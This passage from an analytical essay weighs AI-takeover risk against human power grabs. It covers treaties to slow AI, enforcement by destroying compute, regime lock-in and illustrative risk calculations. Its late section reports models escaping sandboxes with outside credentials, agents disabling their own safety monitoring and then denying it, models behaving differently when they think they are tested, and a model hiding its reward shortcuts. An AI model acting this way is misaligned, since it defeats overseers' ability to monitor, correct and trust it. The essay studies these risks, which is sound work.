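The deal would allow countries to build far more computing power during the slowdown, all of which they could use to race if the deal collapsed. The proposal therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each side could destroy the other's new data centers. American chips would work only while they received codes from China, and vice versa. As a second safeguard, the United States might build its new data centers in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where the other side could seize them without attacking its rival's home territory.

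Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden buildings. He reckons that total computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and a further 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. So if the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks. In 2040 it would take about 14 hours, so a government that took a day to decide whether to destroy its rival's computers would be too late.

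Davidson is also not convinced that a government would enforce the deal. Nuclear deterrence works because a country considering an attack expects its enemy to strike back. Here the country enforcing the deal would suffer the retaliation. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centers, China would lose its own as well. Both would then fall back on older, stored chips, and China's computing power would drop from about half of America's to a tenth. To prevent quick rebuilding, the attacks would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

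Kokotajlo thinks the high cost is partly an advantage, because nobody would destroy data centers over a trade dispute. He accepts that governments might back down if a rival's project looked probably safe, but argues that years of slower, public research would still have left the world better prepared than it is now. This is a reasonable defense of slowing down, but it doesn't answer Davidson's worry that the extra computers would make a failure much worse.

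Davidson would rather ban new data centers and chip factories at first and let software improve slowly. If this proved unsafe, governments could add hardware later, but they would find it very hard to destroy hardware they already depended on. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and that the safest kinds of AI may need more computing power. Software is also easier for a secret project to steal. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer. He is sympathetic to Plan A, but he also worries that it would bring China level with the United States, so that China might win the race if the deal collapsed.

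### Who settles disagreements?

In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. American regulators want to ban the research, but Chinese regulators think it is fine. The two presidents threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that binds both countries.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments sign agreements to have some other way to settle disputes. Few leaders would let a rival cripple their economy without first knowing how disagreements would be resolved. A tie-breaking vote would also be hard to arrange, because a rule that suited Washington would probably not suit Beijing. Kokotajlo replied that his group had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better design. He thinks that even without one, transparency and the threat of destruction would be better than the present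 situation.

The same critique warns about surveillance. By the 2030s people would use AI for nearly everything, from planning a business to running for office, and the proposed monitoring would give governments physical access to what they typed. The plan includes services that keep no record of their customers' requests, but it allows full protection for only the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, a millionth of the computing power that could run with no such protection. Kokotajlo said the plan would still work if a much larger share of computing power had this protection.

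A commenter doubted that governments would choose the private version. The commenter argued that for any plan that spreads power, there is a similar plan that gives more of it to whoever is in charge, and that those people will prefer the plan that gives them more. China, for example, would have little reason to agree to Plan A with privacy if it could have Plan A without it. Voters in a democracy might insist on privacy, but only if they noticed the difference and cared about it before the monitoring was in place.

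### A country that refuses inspection

A slowdown centralizes the power to decide what everyone else may build, even though it needn't merge any companies or give one project the best AI. Under MIRI's treaty, the American and Chinese governments would know where nearly all the advanced chips were, monitor the leading researchers and decide when to end the halt. Supporters can answer that the public could consent to this, that several governments would share control, and that they could lift the restrictions later, whereas a dictator with an obedient superintelligence might stay in power permanently.

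Suppose a country that hasn't joined the treaty has 50,000 H100 chips in one data center and refuses to admit inspectors. It says it uses them for medical research and weather forecasts, which may be true. If it is lying, those chips could exceed the treaty's upper limit in less than six hours, so the coalition can't safely wait for proof. The coalition cuts off the supply of chips and imposes sanctions. If these fail, the coalition has to attack the data center or accept the uncertainty.

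Consent, shared control and reversibility do little for this country. Its citizens never agreed to the treaty, and it has no vote on the council. The coalition can lift sanctions but can't undo deaths from an attack. To the people living there, enforcement might feel much like a pivotal act.

The coalition would still differ in an important way from a team carrying out a pivotal act, because it would rely on trade and armed forces that its members already have, while the team might have a superintelligence that nobody could resist. The coalition would have great but not absolute power over the country, which could hold out for a time, look for allies or demand concessions. The coalition's members could also quarrel or change their governments.

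But smaller countries would lose some of the protection they now get from the rivalry between the United States and China. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, complains that Plan A treats countries such as Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than as governments with their own interests. Davidson describes a problem that would arise if Europe instead caught up and built some of its data centers within China's reach. The United States would then have to trust China to destroy them if Europe cheated.

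If the United States or China refused inspection, nobody could force it to comply without risking nuclear war. The two strongest countries would therefore observe a halt only while each thought it worthwhile, but weaker countries could be forced to observe it. Giving other countries real votes would make the treaty fairer. MIRI's researchers expect to add council members, but they want to keep the number of members needed to change the treaty small so that the council can respond quickly.

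### Can rivals agree to slow down?

Statements from China are encouraging because they show that officials there take the danger seriously. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reported that Xi called for a "symphony of global cooperation" at a conference in Shanghai in July. He also said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). An updated version of the MIRI piece notes that in September the body that sets China's main AI standards wrote that AI had begun to show a trend toward recursive self-improvement. However, the autumn's talks with the United States produced no known promise to slow down.

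China may also see little need for a deal. It leads the United States in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else, and might not believe that being a few months behind in AI could be fatal. Kokotajlo agrees that this would give China less reason to sign, but adds that the United States would have more reason to sign if China caught up.

Checking compliance looks more feasible than reaching an agreement. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centers, and that monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new one. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also finds workable ways to verify some agreements, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons.

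Kokotajlo now regrets that in his scenario almost nothing important happens before the deal with China. He told Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040* that serious American regulation would probably be easier to achieve than a deal and would make one more likely. He expects that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones. He was encouraged that about 1,000 AI company employees had signed a petition asking for the government to be able to slow AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed it.

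The companies would find it harder to arrange a pause among themselves, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. Publicly calling for an AI slowdown isn't such an agreement, but company lawyers still have a reason to discourage even useful conversations about a joint pause. Antitrust law also guards against concentrated power, since a broad exemption would let the leading companies decide in private how quickly everyone else gets better AI. If Congress set the pace instead, the companies wouldn't need to agree with one another, and voters would know who was responsible.

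## Which is the greater danger, takeover by AI or by people?

Much of the disagreement about centralizing AI development comes from whether people worry more about a takeover by AI or by humans. Suppose two advisers agree that merging the American AI companies would make an AI takeover somewhat less likely and a human power grab somewhat more likely. They could still give opposite advice if one expects AI to escape control and the other expects a president or chief executive to abuse it.

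### What people estimate

Estimates of the risk from misaligned AI vary widely, with MIRI and Forethought near opposite ends of the range. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, from 2025, human extinction is the default outcome if governments don't halt the technology. The institute's research leaders put the probability of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought put the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10%.

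MIRI's estimate comes partly from its view of how developers train AI. Developers reward behavior they can observe, but can't check which goals produced it. Evolution similarly gave people a taste for sweet and fatty food because it once kept them well nourished, and now they invent junk food. MIRI expects a superintelligence to pursue distorted versions of what its developers wanted in the same way. Because MIRI thinks developers are extremely far from being able to "make wishes" with such a system, people there can worry less about human power grabs without trusting anyone with power.

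Few people have published estimates of both risks. Davidson gave both in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview about his report *AI-enabled coups*. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, which he called "very made up", and the chance of an AI takeover at about the same. He thinks a few companies will probably control extremely powerful AI with little to restrain them. He is less sure that a leader would build a secret loyalty into the AI, or that the plot would then work. He suggested 40% for each of these two steps, which gives 16% rather than 10%, and added that the total should perhaps be higher because either a company or the government's leaders could attempt a coup.

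These figures are hard to compare. MIRI's figure is for extinction, Davidson's coup figure covers a single country, and Wei Dai's 50% chance of disaster even if alignment succeeds includes many things besides coups. The same person may also give very different numbers. MIRI quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years is reasonable, and on another occasion as putting the existential threat above 50%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine such odds.

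Some bad futures fit neither category. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government bit by bit, without any person or AI seizing power. A forecaster who counts this as an AI takeover will give a higher probability of takeover than one who doesn't.

### A worked example

Davidson and Hadshar doubt that AI takeover is likely enough to outweigh the harm of concentrated power, but they say they haven't modeled the trade-off. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what the trade-off depends on. If *a* is the chance of an AI takeover, and *h* is the chance of a human power grab if AI doesn't take over, the chance of either is *a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*.

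Suppose a merger cuts the risk of AI takeover by a fifth but raises *h* from 3% to 8%. The table gives the total risk for an optimist, who starts with an 8% risk of AI takeover, and for a pessimist, who starts with 80%. It also shows two other ways the merger might turn out.

| Illustrative case | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| No merger | 10.8% | 80.6% |
| Merger cuts AI-takeover risk by a fifth, *h* rises to 8% | 13.9% | 66.9% |
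| Merger doesn't cut AI-takeover risk, *h* rises to 8% | 15.4% | 81.6% |
| Merger cuts AI-takeover risk by a fifth, *h* stays at 3% | 9.2% | 65.1% |

If the merger works as assumed, the optimist should oppose it, because it removes 1.6 percentage points of AI-takeover risk and adds 4.7 points of power-grab risk. The pessimist should support it, because it removes 16 points and adds about two. With these numbers, the merger lowers total risk for anyone whose initial estimate of AI-takeover risk is above about 21%.

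But the merger helps the pessimist only if it makes AI takeover less likely. Davidson and Hadshar don't expect it to reduce that risk much, partly because they think it would intensify the race with China. If the merger doesn't change the risk of AI takeover, both the optimist and the pessimist are worse off, though the pessimist's total rises by only one point.

The calculation also treats a dictatorship as being as bad as an AI takeover. If the optimist thinks a dictatorship is less than about a third as bad, a merger that cuts AI-takeover risk by a fifth becomes worthwhile even though *h* rises. The pessimist would oppose that merger only if they thought a dictatorship was about seven times as bad as an AI takeover.

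In practice the two risks are connected. Davidson points out that a president might stage a coup with military robots controlled by a misaligned AI that only seems loyal. If the coup succeeded, the AI could later get rid of the president. A merger that made coups easier might therefore make AI takeover more likely too.

On the other hand, Davidson thinks a very carefully designed central project could make a coup less likely than it is now, because so little restrains the companies. He still expects several well-regulated projects to be safer than one. The last row of the table is based on a weaker assumption, that good design only keeps *h* from rising. Even then, both the optimist and the pessimist gain from the merger, so the quality of the design can matter more than how they rank the two dangers.

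### Would a dictator be worse than an AI?

An AI takeover wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people alive would die, and that the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. AIs that didn't care about people at all would probably kill them as a by-product of expanding industry, for example by boiling the oceans. But keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach, so even a very slight concern for them might be enough to save them. One of Greenblatt's readers gave no more than a 10–15% chance that AIs would have even that much concern. If Greenblatt is right, many people would survive, but, like most people under a world dictator, they would have no power over what happened next.

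In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leans toward thinking that a human takeover would be worse. He argues that developers deliberately train AI to be honest and kind, and can watch it constantly during training, whereas evolution often favored selfishness in people. He also argues that a person who would seize the world is likely to be much less moral than average, and might be vengeful or sadistic.

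An AI that seized the world would be worse than the average AI too, since its developers would have failed to make it accept human control. But Davidson thinks they might still have given it fairly decent values. He acknowledges that his argument is weaker because developers will increasingly train AI on tasks that a computer can score, such as programming. This training rewards AI for getting things done and may do little to make it kind.

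In the LessWrong comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader thought the argument was correct if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard, and expected this kind of training to make it hard. Another pointed out that AIs trained by trial and error often learn goals their trainers never intended. This second reader argued that hardly any capable person wants humanity to die out, but that many of the goals an AI might acquire by accident would lead to extinction.

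Someone replied that nobody has ever had enough power to test what people would do with it. They argued that past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, and that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with a machine he liked better. The reader who had raised extinction answered that most of what people want, apart from physical comfort, involves other people, so even a tyrant who wants everyone to cower needs some people alive. The reader added that things can get better as long as some people are alive.

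Davidson is persuasive about the kind of person who would seize the world. His case for the AI is weaker, because it relies on the good behavior of models that have not seized power. The worse alignment has failed, the less we can infer from that behavior about what an AI would do with total power. The possibility of later improvement also favors the dictator, but only if the dictatorship can end.

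### How long could a dictatorship last?

In one of Davidson's examples, a military government in Ghana handed back power because so much of society was dissatisfied and the country couldn't function without its cooperation. A ruler with enough capable AI wouldn't need that cooperation.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill lists the other things that bring regimes down: rulers die, their successors want something else, citizens rebel and foreign countries interfere. He argues that advanced technology could remove all of these limits. If Stalin had been able to copy his own mind, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, police and army with copies of himself. A future dictator might not need secret police, because the regime could design new citizens, human or digital, to support it.

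*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) explains how a regime could keep its goals from drifting. It would store them in an AI and keep error-checked copies in many places. When officials faced a new problem, they could start a fresh copy of the original AI, explain the situation and ask for its judgment. If copies disagreed because of small differences in what they had learned, the majority would decide. A regime with uncontested military and economic dominance could probably last for millions of years this way.

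They claim that such a regime is feasible, not that it is likely. They acknowledge that almost nobody may want to create an institution they couldn't change later. That is less comforting if the founder is a dictator, who could keep the right to change the institution and deny that right to everyone else.

The economist Robin Hanson is skeptical that one power could impose fixed values everywhere. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to MacAskill's earlier work, he argues that only a single AI that improves itself explosively seems capable of this, and he has long doubted that this will happen. He adds that even a power that dominated Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. His first objection is the important one, because if several countries keep AI of similar strength, they may be able to stop a dictator in one of them from taking over the rest.

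But they might not be able to help the people inside that country. A coup in the United States would also be more dangerous to the world than one in a small state. Davidson thinks American democracy would probably share some of the benefits of AI with other countries, because its companies would compete to sell it and many Americans would oppose dominating their allies. A dictator could instead force the companies to charge the rest of the world extortionate prices, or refuse to sell to it.

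An AI takeover could last as long as a takeover by people, for many of the same reasons. An AI doesn't age, and it can copy itself. So permanence isn't a strong reason to fear one more than the other, except that a human ruler might have a change of heart, and if an AI takeover caused extinction, nobody would be left to benefit from a change of heart.

### How well do AI models obey in late 2026?

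Recent tests and incidents give some support to both sides. Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Mythos 5.2 would break out of a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5.

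That is a great improvement if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. A model might behave better when it thinks it is being watched, as people often do.

In October, OpenAI described two cases outside of tests in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that the company thought this might be harmless persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

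Google found that correcting a model can teach it to hide its behavior. Its report *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalized a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts much less, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

This evidence makes AI takeover look somewhat more worrying. Some of the failures affect the monitoring and tests that developers rely on to catch failures, so Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of below 10% looks somewhat harder to defend than when they published it. But the evidence doesn't come close to establishing MIRI's figure of 90%, since the models do what people ask most of the time. MIRI would answer that an AI can comply while that is convenient.

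The difficulty of making AI safe doesn't make a human power grab look much less worrying. To be safe from AI takeover, people need a superintelligence to behave well every time it has a chance to seize power, but people plotting a coup can manage with less reliable AI. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed with only 10% of military AI systems secretly loyal to the plotters, if the other 90% did nothing during the crisis.

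### Measures against both dangers

Making AI more obedient reduces the risk that AI takes over, but it can help a person who is plotting to seize power. Davidson thinks this trade-off matters mostly when people know that alignment has worked, because a president who knew that AI was unreliable would be foolish to give it an army. Other measures don't involve this trade-off.

One safeguard against both dangers is to keep teams inside an AI company apart. The people who shape a model's character are probably the best placed to give it a secret loyalty. If they can also read the code another team uses to test for misalignment, they can teach the model to pass the tests. Keeping the tests from them would make this harder, and would also make ordinary training less likely to accidentally teach a misaligned model to pass them.

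Armed forces could also adopt AI more slowly and buy it from several developers, so that neither a misaligned AI nor a plotter's AI controlled most of the weapons. Davidson and Hadshar also suggest improving security against theft and requiring projects to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable AI. That body would need limits too, since whoever controlled it could favor one project over the rest.

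*Extreme power concentration* ranks AI takeover as the most pressing problem, but says only a few dozen people are working to prevent AI from concentrating power. Davidson also considers AI takeover the more important danger, yet thinks additional work on coups would do more good because so few people are doing it.

If a set of such measures cut both risks in the worked example by a fifth, without any merger, the optimist's total risk would fall from 10.8% to 8.6% and the pessimist's from 80.6% to 64.9%. Both totals would be lower than under any merger in the table, and the optimist and the pessimist could support the measures without first agreeing on which danger is greater.
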